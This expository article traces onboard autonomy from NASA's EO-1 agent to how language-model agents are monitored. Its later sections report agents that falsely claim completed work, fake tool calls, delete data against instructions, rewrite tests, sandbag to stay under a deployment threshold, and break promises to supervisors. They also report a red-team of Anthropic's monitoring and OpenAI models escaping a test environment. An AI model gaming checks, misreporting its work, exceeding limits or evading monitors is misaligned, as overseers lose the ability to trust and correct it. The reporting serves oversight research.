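*MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a NASA lessons-learned entry, reports that errors in Curiosity's flash memory made several software tasks hang. Unlike Spirit's computer, which the health monitor had reset repeatedly, Curiosity's did not reset at all. A watchdog timer should have forced a reboot when it reached zero, but its countdown kept restarting even though the tasks had hung. Without intervention, Curiosity could have run out of power in three to six days.

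Because the live status reports still worked, controllers could see the problem early. Within 16 hours of the first error message, they switched Curiosity to its backup computer with a command that bypassed the flight software. The entry recommends that future spacecraft be able to send live telemetry without a working file system and have a minimum set of hardware commands for recovering from faults when the flight software cannot help.

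## Earth Observing-1: an onboard agent in routine use

Controllers rescued Spirit and Curiosity with commands that bypassed the failed software. The engineers of Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth, prepared a similar way to bypass an AI agent before giving it routine control. The Remote Agent had controlled Deep Space 1 for only 35 hours in total, but EO-1's agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft software, ran from 2004 to 2017. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, it took more than 67,000 images and issued about three million commands.

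### What the agent decided

People on the ground sent the satellite a daily file of goals, which listed the images they wanted and the scheduled contacts with ground stations. The agent made a schedule, carried it out and analysed some of the images onboard. In an example from JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the software checked an image of Mount Etna for fresh lava. It sent the image to Earth if it found any, and otherwise could move on to the next target on its list. Other programs looked for clouds, floods and changes in ice.

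Scientists had to keep their instructions simple. They could request another image of the same place on the next pass, but not on each of the next five, because the agent needed the time of every pass in advance. A prediction two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, a large error when an image takes only eight seconds. The agent also did not control the engine burns that adjusted the satellite's orbit.

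### From experiment to normal operations

EO-1 launched in November 2000 on a mission meant to last 18 months, according to eoPortal's *EO-1 (Earth Observing-1)*, so the satellite had already met its original aims before the team installed the agent. They gave the agent control in stages. In March 2003, they tested only its cloud detection. That summer, the satellite carried out plans that software had produced on Earth. When they tested whether the agent could delete cloudy images, they replaced the deletion with a dummy command so that people could check each decision against the image.

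In November 2003, the agent's processor restarted while the satellite was taking an image. Fault protection then cut the processor's power, which erased the agent's logs, much as a power cut had erased NEAR's recordings. The engineers could not reproduce the restart on the ground. After inspecting the code, they concluded that it happened because the agent's work had kept a memory-checking task from running every eight seconds as required.

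The agent took its first image and sent it to Earth on 8 January 2004. By May it had completed 20 successful tests, five each of taking images, sending them to Earth, selecting data and choosing a new target. The EO-1 mission adopted it as its main operations system that November and ran it around the clock from January 2005. Annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and the mission's manager attributed about half of the saving to the agent.

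### Layers of authority

A command from the agent had to pass through several layers of software, each of which could stop it. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe them from top to bottom:

1. The planner scheduled activities over tens of minutes or longer. It checked requests from scientists and from the image-analysis software against a model of the satellite's limits.
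2. The executive turned each activity into commands. It checked that conditions were right before sending a command, then that the command had arrived, and later that it had produced the expected effect.
3. The bridge passed the agent's commands to the satellite's ordinary flight software. Operators could tell it to block all of them, or to shut down part or all of the agent.
4. Fault protection, in the flight software, rejected dangerous commands from any source, including people on Earth.

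One of the satellite's instruments, Hyperion, could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. The planner therefore scheduled a switch-off with every switch-on. The executive timed how long the instrument had been on and turned it off if the planned command did not. If both failed, fault protection shut it down.

The agent also ran on the data recorder's processor, so a crash would not stop the main computer. But the layers were not fully independent. The planner relied on the executive for its information about the satellite, so wrong or late data could cause errors in both. The executive also skipped several checks on commands that needed precise timing, because telemetry did not always reach it soon enough. JPL's validation report says that without these checks, the executive could no longer ensure that the commands were safe.

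Each part of the agent had its own telemetry. The bridge and the executive counted the commands and scripts they had handled. The planner reported conflicts in the schedule, the changes it made to resolve them, and any differences between the satellite's expected and actual state. Detailed logs stayed onboard until someone on the ground requested them.

By July 2005, the mission had recorded about 25 anomalies, four of which had caused it to lose images. The most common cause was an error in the agent's model of the satellite.

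### A transmission that the executive refused to start

In July 2004, EO-1 was due to send its stored images to a ground station and then erase them. Before switching the transmitter on, the executive had to check that the transmitter's voltage and current were at the correct level. Those readings were valid only when the transmitter was already on, so the executive did not switch it on.

It sent warnings to the ground, where operators also saw that no images were arriving. They started the transmission by hand. No data were lost. A second rule allowed the executive to erase the images only after a successful transmission, so it had rejected the erase command too.

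Engineers studied the logs, found the faulty rule and removed it. Their tests had missed it because the test equipment had no transmitter, and the simulated readings were always those of a transmitter that was on.

### A contact that the planner cancelled

On 31 January 2005, the agent failed to start a scheduled contact with the ground. Several hours earlier, operators had made an unscheduled contact and manually switched on the satellite's transceiver. The executive recorded the change and passed it to the planner.

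The planner's model allowed a switch-on command only when the transceiver was off. The next contact began with that command, but the transceiver was already on, so the planner deleted the contact. The operators switched the transceiver off at the end of their session, but the planner did not restore the contact because adding an activity so close to its start time was risky.

The agent had detected the new state correctly but had no information that it was temporary. Operators discovered the deletion when the contact did not begin, and worked out the reason from telemetry. They then removed the rule from the model. Tran and colleagues also suggest that a planner should put off resolving a conflict until it has to, since some conflicts disappear on their own.

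The deleted contact was also one of the agent's chances to report. An agent that schedules its own contacts with its overseers may cancel one as it would any other task, unless its designers prevent this.

### Eleven lost images and a silent planner

On 21 February 2005, operators noticed that they were receiving no images. The planner had tried to separate two overlapping observations and had left the satellite in an unusual state. All later observations conflicted with that state, so the planner kept deleting them, and the mission lost 11 images.

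The operators could not tell why this was happening, so they stopped the agent. Engineers later found the cause in the planner's telemetry and wrote a patch. They also considered adding a separate module to detect when the satellite had been in an unusual state for too long and request a return to normal, but decided this would change the system too much.

A similar conflict on 19 June left the instrument covers open, and the planner again began deleting observations. This time it kept a command to turn the satellite back towards the Earth. The executive had a rule against turning with the covers open, so it closed them first. The satellite was then back in a normal state, and the planner could schedule observations again. The executive had repaired the effect of the planner's error without identifying the error, which engineers still had to correct.

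The planner stopped completely on 2 May 2005, after a new ground procedure deleted the file of goals while the planner was reading it. After the agent missed two scheduled contacts in a row, operators contacted it manually. They received telemetry from every part of the agent except the planner, and this immediately narrowed the search for the fault. The file-reading code came from another supplier and was hard to repair, so the team changed the ground procedure instead.

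### Livingstone 2: diagnosis without repair

In September 2004, NASA added a diagnosis program called Livingstone 2 to the agent. Like the first Livingstone on Deep Space 1, it compared sensor readings with a model's predictions. It could also keep several explanations for a fault and revise them later. Livingstone 2 monitored two imaging instruments and the data recorder, and reported faults to the ground without trying to repair them.

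*Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, describes a test in which one sensor indicated that an instrument's cover had not fully opened. Livingstone 2 reported two possible explanations, a failed sensor or a cover stuck partway. Later in the test, the agent commanded the cover to close, and a second sensor confirmed that it had. A stuck cover could not have closed, so Livingstone 2 dropped that explanation and kept the sensor failure.

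The program sent three kinds of telemetry: possible faults with their relative likelihood, changes in the state of components, and a heartbeat. The satellite's existing monitors mostly compared one reading with a limit, so a single power failure could set off many alarms. Livingstone 2 could trace those alarms to the power supply and report that the other components were probably healthy.

The team defined 17 test scenarios, two of normal operation and 15 with simulated faults. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, report success in 16 of them. In ground tests, the program had missed a fault in a component that the agent switched on and off in quick succession, because the second command came before the reading that would have shown the first had failed.

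Livingstone 2 also ran for at least 143 days of ordinary operations, including one stretch of 55 days. No real fault occurred in the equipment it monitored, so the experiment does not show how well it would have detected one. It raised false alarms in two of the long runs. In one, this happened because the agent took an image during a transmission whose commands Livingstone 2 did not receive. In the other, the processor was so busy that the report of a command arrived after the report of its effect. The paper's conclusion describes the 55-day run as free of false alarms, but its table of results lists some at the end.

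Operators would have needed more from the program before relying on it. It did not indicate how serious a fault was or how soon someone had to act. Once it had reported a fault, it generally kept reporting it until somebody shut the program down, even if the component had recovered. Its model also left out the agent's own software, so it could not have diagnosed the planner's errors.

### Onboard autonomy in 2025 and 2026

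Newer satellites can react within a single pass. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives a satellite 60 to 90 seconds to choose what to photograph. The satellite points its camera 40 to 50 degrees ahead, analyses the image for clouds or heat, and then turns to photograph the best target as it passes over.

The first flight test took place in July 2025. It covered cloud avoidance, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025). JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* reports that the satellite completed the process in under 90 seconds without human involvement. These decisions are about the scene below the satellite, not its own health.

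Another recent test did concern the state of the spacecraft themselves, but only their position. SatNews' *NASA Demonstrates GPS-Free Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation System on Starling Swarm* (2026) reports that a group of small satellites navigated without GPS.

Research on diagnosis still largely uses simulations. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) note that designers have traditionally built fault protection to handle one fault at a time. They connected a diagnosis program to a simulated spacecraft with spare sensors and actuators (devices that move the spacecraft, such as reaction wheels). When several parts failed, the program identified them and checked whether the remaining parts were enough to keep control. If they were, the spacecraft could continue with reduced performance instead of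 entering safe mode unnecessarily.

In *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues tested two ways of detecting a gradual fault. They simulated 50 normal orbits and three in which a reaction wheel had about ten times the usual friction, enough to spoil some images. Only one method detected the friction consistently. Three examples of a single fault are too few to show how either method would perform in general. The part of the system that would choose a response existed only as a design.

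Spacecraft in flight can check their readings against limits and carry out prepared responses. With simulated faults, EO-1 also distinguished some failed components from failed sensors. People on the ground still diagnose faults that the designers did not anticipate and correct errors in the onboard software. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes detecting and compensating for faults without human help as a challenge.

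Ludwig and colleagues also leave irreversible decisions to people. Their software could respond to a worn reaction wheel by choosing tasks that require less turning, but it could not switch permanently to the backup wheel. It would have to explain each decision to the operators.

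## Software agents: status reports compared with the record

Ludwig and colleagues want satellite software to explain each of its decisions to the operators. Language-model agents already write such explanations, usually in a summary at the end of a task. In 2026, several research groups compared these summaries with evidence of what the agents had done and found that many were false or left out something important.

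### A deleted secret that was still in the mailbox

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 AI researchers tried to make six agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server. Each agent could also edit every file in its workspace, including its instructions and daily logs, so the logs were closer to self-reports than to records.

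One of the researchers, who did not own the agent Ash, emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she insisted, it suggested resetting its email account, and she approved. Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine, which cut off its access to email, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

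A log of Ash's commands would have shown a successful reset, but Ash drew the wrong conclusion from it. The owner found the mistake by checking the mailbox.

Other reports were accurate but incomplete. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a file up to date and monitor it, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. In another test, two agents instructed to answer each other's messages continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the units in which models process text, each often a short word or part of one. That many tokens cost little, but the agents' instructions included no stopping point.

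OpenClaw's developers use the word "heartbeat" for a scheduled check, not a signal like a spacecraft's. Every 30 minutes, the harness prompts the model to go through a checklist and look for anything that needs attention. If the model replies that nothing does, the harness discards the reply and the owner sees nothing. Scheduled tasks often failed to start during the study, and an owner who sees nothing can't tell whether the check found no problems or never ran. The SIRTF proposal had the same weakness.

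Agents had already made false reports outside research. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote that a Replit programming agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it.

### How often completion reports are false

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure without trying to measure how common they were. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how common failures were in one kind of work. They gave 12 models up to five jobs each, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. In each job, the agent had to review a set of files that fit into its context window and describe the scope of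 its review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool call's results.

By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. If none of the reports from the 366 complete reviews mentioned a gap, a user would have received 988 reports that seemed complete, and only 37% of them would have come from a complete review.

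The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that read at least part of every file missed 32% of these defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew to look further.

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates do not apply to all work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use, in programming sessions that developers had agreed to publish. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%).

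They also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. After a challenge, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded computer time.

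Checking the finished product can reveal a similar gap. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one agent judged that it had succeeded at every task, but manual checks confirmed success on only 57% of them.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, compared final reports with the record. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it. An overseer can therefore act on admissions without checking them first, and use the time to check claims of success.

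Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents made fewer false claims of success when someone else could check the result. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, agents claimed success in 45% and 47% of failed runs, respectively. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check whether the agent's actions had worked, they did so in 3% of failed runs. Only one setting allowed such checks, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the drop.

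These percentages are not directly comparable because Advani counts failed tasks, Smyth and colleagues count incomplete reviews, and Yang and colleagues count all reports, including those on successful work.

Advani also tested whether other language models could spot the false claims, scoring the models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the five exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple statistical program based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks that were new to it.

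Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and a more specific procedure. Their program split each report into claims and compared each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and it was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. Checking individual claims against the log seems to work better than asking for an overall verdict, although the two studies used different tasks.

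### Recording events outside the agent

A harness can log more than tool calls, time, cost and context use. Without relying on anything the agent writes, the harness and the operating system can also record:

- errors and retries
- every permission the agent used, such as the right to delete files, and every request that the system refused
- every subagent it started, with the instructions it passed on
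- the number of tokens it used.

The instructions to subagents matter because agents often change them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that dropped or altered conditions, such as a price ceiling, when they delegated part of a task. If the record contains only the subagent's result, an overseer cannot tell which agent made the mistake.

A history of events can also reveal what inspecting the finished work would miss. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in environments with planted code that could run in place of a legitimate program module and leave a marker file. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. Some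 agents had also deleted or overwritten the marker file, so its final state was misleading.

Engineers often organise such a record as a trace, a tree of timed events. Each event is a "span" with a start time, an end time, an outcome and a link to the event that started it. The whole task is the root, model calls and tool calls branch off it, and a subagent is a branch with its own calls. *Mind the Metrics* (Koc, Verre and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that makes tracing software, lists prompts, outputs, timings and token use among the data that developers collect.

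Monitoring tools can work with different harnesses more easily if the harnesses use the same names for the same events. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software, is developing a common vocabulary for AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual model calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The database company Greptime (2026) lists recent additions, including details of tool calls, counts of reasoning tokens, and spans for whole workflows.

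The vocabulary is unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that the work has moved to a separate repository, which, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry, still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August 2026. Names can therefore change, and one earlier release renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. A monitor that searches for an old name after such a change finds nothing, and the overseer may mistake the missing data for a sign that nothing is wrong.

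### A test run that never happened

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a date error. The job has five steps: read the code, edit it, install a test program, run the tests and write a summary. In its final message the agent writes, "I fixed the date error, and all tests passed." The trace contains these spans:

| Start (min:s) | Span | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Whole task | Finished at 3:10 |
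| 0:05 | Read the code | Success |
| 0:30 | Edit the code | Success |
| 0:50 | Install the test program | Error: timed out |
| 1:55 | Install the test program (retry) | Error: timed out |
| 3:05 | Write the final message | Success |

The trace has no span for running the tests, probably because the two installations failed. The task's overall status does not show this problem, because "finished" means only that the agent stopped normally.

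An automatic monitor could catch this error by looking for a test command whenever the final message mentions tests. It would also have to check that the agent ran every test the programmer required, and ran them after its last edit. In four of the false reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

It also needs the complete result. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output that began with "Checked". This left one line, which showed that the checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." The checker can print that line even when it finds errors, and a later check did find one.

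If a span is missing, the tests may still have run in a subagent or another program whose events did not reach the trace. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, points out that work can look undone because some tool calls and edits happen outside the chat log. Similarly, lost packets made finished activities look unfinished to the Remote Agent's operators. Here the programmer can resolve the uncertainty by installing the test program and running the tests.

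### Running out of context

Just as Spirit ran out of memory, an agent can run out of space in its context window. The number of tokens in the window differs from the total the model has processed. Suppose that a window holds 200,000 tokens, the instructions take up 10,000, and each step adds 2,500. After 60 steps, the window contains 160,000 tokens and is 80% full. But the model receives the whole text again at every call, so it has processed about 5 million tokens in total. The agent can tell from how full the window is that the harness will soon have to remove something. The total processed largely determines the cost, although providers often charge less for text that they have recently processed.

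According to Anthropic's documentation, some of its models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, receive their token budget at the start of a conversation and the remaining amount after each tool call. Without this count, a model has to guess how much space is left. Like Spirit's free-memory data, the count is no use if nobody examines it, so the overseer needs to see it too.

Agents do not always use the space available in their context windows. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents skipped files that would have fit. The researchers also cite studies in which agents stopped early or left some of their allotted tool calls unused.

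In compaction, a harness summarises older text to free space. Before this step, OpenClaw prompts the model to save important information to its memory files, so the model has to choose what to keep without knowing which details will matter later. Compacting 150,000 tokens to 5,000 removes about 97% of the text from the window.

The summary may keep a conclusion, such as "tests passed", and lose the tool results that would support or contradict it. A trace outside the context window would still contain those results. Yang and colleagues point out that anyone who continues the work, whether a person or another agent, is likely to read the report without retracing the steps behind it. Later work can then rely on an error in the report. They propose that progress notes give the evidence for each result and list unfinished checks separately, but they have not tested whether this helps.

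An agent can also be wrong about what its context still contains. When a researcher complained that Ash had published her name, the agent removed the researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone. But the names were still in the current session's context, as another researcher discovered when Ash mentioned that it knew her.

### Gaps in developers' monitoring of their own agents

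AI companies also run agents internally and monitor them with automated systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when outside assessors worked inside a company.

In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have had great difficulty finding this flaw.

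The second assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during internal tests. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

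Some of the transcripts were unreliable too. Smyth and colleagues, citing METR, report that at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that executes a tool call therefore has to log it somewhere the agent cannot write to.

A monitor can also miss what subagents do. Programming tools store subagents' activity in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those logs separately before they could measure which files an agent had read. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs. A monitor that read only the main session could have missed the subagents' tool calls in all 61 and wrongly concluded that some files had not been read. The main agent may also fail to catch a subagent's false report. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

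### Logging and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for logging and human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent can be high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes education and the administration of justice. A general programming agent would usually not be high-risk.

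Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The provider that develops a system and the organisation that uses it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article does not explicitly require that an agent be unable to edit its own log.

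Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them remember that people tend to rely too much on automated output.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that work largely without people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that supervision after the event is an ineffective way to manage the risks of autonomous AI. For example, a log can help explain why an agent deleted a database, but the data may be gone by the time someone reads the log.

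In June 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

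## OpenAI's confessions: a separate report rewarded for honesty

An agent's closing summary informs the overseer, but developers also score it as part of the agent's work during training, so a confident summary can earn a better score than an accurate one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) proposes asking for a separate report, called a confession, which training rewards only for honesty.

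### From the answer to the confession

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The judge is often another language model. Confession training has four steps:

1. The model receives a task and gives its answer.
2. A judge scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety, style and other qualities.
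3. A system message, which comes from the developer's software and not from the user, asks the model for a confession about that answer.
4. A separate judge scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the score for the answer.

The confession has three parts. The model first lists every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including implied ones. It then analyses whether the answer satisfied each one. Finally, it lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls. The judge checks that the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the last part covers the real uncertainties.

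In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter describing a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" without making the lengths match. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In its confession, the model reported that it had described a new sport but had not met the word counts.

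If developers always knew when the model broke a rule, they could penalize the violation directly and would have little use for a confession. The judge does not need to know this beforehand, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special ones. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used confession training 25% of the time.

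### Why one combined reward would teach concealment

Suppose an agent cheats on a programming task by rewriting the tests so that they pass. The task is worth 10 points and an honest report is worth 2. Unless the agent admits the cheating, a judge misses it 80% of the time.

Under a combined reward, one judge reads both the answer and the report. If the agent conceals the cheating, it has an 80% chance of getting all 12 points and a 20% chance of getting none, an average of 9.6. If it admits the cheating, it loses the 10 points for the task and keeps the 2 for honesty.

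Under separate rewards, the judge of the answer never sees the report, so the answer earns 8 points on average whatever the report contains. An honest report adds 2 points, while a false one adds 1.6 on average because the second judge also misses the cheating 80% of the time.

| | Agent conceals the cheating | Agent admits the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 9.6 points | 2 points |
| Separate rewards | 9.6 points | 10 points |

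Concealment earns the same under both schemes, but with separate rewards an agent no longer loses points for admitting that it cheated. With a combined reward, honesty would have to be worth more than 40 points, four times the value of the task, for admitting to score higher than concealing. Separate rewards do not discourage cheating, which still earns 8 points. OpenAI accepts this and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it.

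The example assumes that the judge always accepts a true admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty can earn more reward even with a much less reliable judge. They imagine a hard problem that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking, so faking has the higher expected reward. If a dishonest confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time. They expect it usually will, because a model that cheated deliberately can point out how it did so, and the judge has to verify only that.

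This argument is weaker when a confession reports no violations, because the judge has nothing specific to verify and checking the confession may be as hard as checking the original answer. If the judge in the example missed every false denial, lying and admitting would both earn 10 points, and training would favour neither.

The balance can also shift during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models trained on logic problems where one verdict came with a certificate that a program could check and the other could not be checked. Models that first trained with a generous reward for checked verdicts stayed at least 67% honest after the researchers cut that reward. When the same model trained with the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 steps. These were ordinary answers, not confessions, but the same problem could arise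 with a confession judge if a model learned to bluff before it learned to write convincing admissions.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its most capable models, to produce confessions. It tested the model on new kinds of tasks designed to get it to scheme (secretly pursue a goal), hack rewards, break instructions or invent facts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an outside summary, counts 12 evaluations, including an impossible request for a script that runs in essentially no time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a diagram in which an agent manipulates a timer to pass its programming tests and then admits it in the confession.

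The rate of missed admissions averaged 4.4% across the evaluations. OpenAI defines this as the probability that the model disobeys its instructions and then does not confess, so it is a share of all cases, not just of violations. The model therefore failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it disobeyed in half of the cases, or 44% if it disobeyed in a tenth of them. The tests were designed to induce violations, so 9% is probably closer to the truth.

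A model can also make the opposite error and confess to a violation that did not happen. OpenAI attributes most errors of both kinds to honest confusion, but its text gives no overall rate for false admissions. An overseer would need that rate, because false admissions can easily outnumber real ones if violations are rare. However, Barak and colleagues report that when the model had behaved well, it usually said so or did not mention the bad behaviour at all, even before confession training.

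Training made more difference when the model had misbehaved. Barak and colleagues used a newer version of the training and had another model sort the confessions into five categories, ranging from a clear admission that the behaviour had broken an objective to an outright denial. After training, more confessions were clear admissions, and fewer expressed uncertainty about whether the behaviour had occurred.

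That improvement may come as much from more careful checking as from greater honesty. The evaluations tempted the model to misbehave in its answer but did not necessarily give it a reason to lie in its confession. So they are better evidence that training helps a model identify its violations than that it would make a deceptive model tell the truth.

OpenAI's experiment with a weak judge is more informative on this point, because the model was learning to deceive. The researchers used a model that was bad at counting to judge both the answers and the confessions in tasks with word limits, like the letter with 12-word and 18-word sentences. During training, the model learned to fool this judge with false labels, so the judge caught fewer failed answers. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and eventually it confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

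A poor judge can thus train honest confessions when the violation is easy to verify once someone has pointed it out, as with a miscounted sentence. A subtle security flaw, or a biased choice among several reasonable options, may be hard to verify even then.

### Mistakes the model does not recognise

OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed admissions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but an unnoticed mistake can do as much harm as a hidden one. Ash, the agent that reset its own email account and reported that a secret was gone, might have repeated that claim in an honest confession, and its owner would still have had to check the mailbox.

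Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that, because a confession has a fixed structure, a model might honestly answer every question its developers thought to ask and still omit a problem they had not anticipated. The model can report some unanticipated problems in the list of uncertainties, but a chain of thought can reveal problems that none of the questions cover.

Barak and colleagues also suggest that a model may have an advantage over an outside reader because, while writing the confession, it can draw on the internal processing behind its answer, including parts it never put into words. How much access models have to their own states is a separate question. They had not yet measured whether this access improves confessions, but they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's.

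### Whether the confession gives the real cause

A confession can correctly identify a violation without explaining why it happened. One evaluation tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that in most of them the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

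They regard these as borderline cases, but the missing motive matters to an overseer. An overseer who sees only the wrong answers may conclude that the model lacks an ability, when its motive of avoiding a threshold suggests that it is hiding that ability.

Barak and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could use confessions to detect what had influenced an answer, such as a hint or a bias. In many cases, a monitor given the confession did worse than one given the chain of thought, although confessions helped in other cases. They consider these tests a poor match for the method, because confessions cover broken rules rather than influences.

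OpenAI responds by using both confessions and chains of thought as evidence. A confession identifies the violation, and a chain of thought may show how the model arrived at it. OpenAI also found that confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people cannot read.

### Models that side with their grader

Another objection is that a model may learn to report whatever the judge rewards. OpenAI answers that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to get a high score from the judge. But a model that is honest for this reason might stop being honest when it expects a different reward.

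In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns a reward. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader (the automated judge that scores the model) that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

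The researchers put this information into training documents because a model might disbelieve it in a prompt, or recognize it as a test and act accordingly. They then gave each copy a programming task that required a restricted tool. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool, and the researchers measured how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
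|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Later in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

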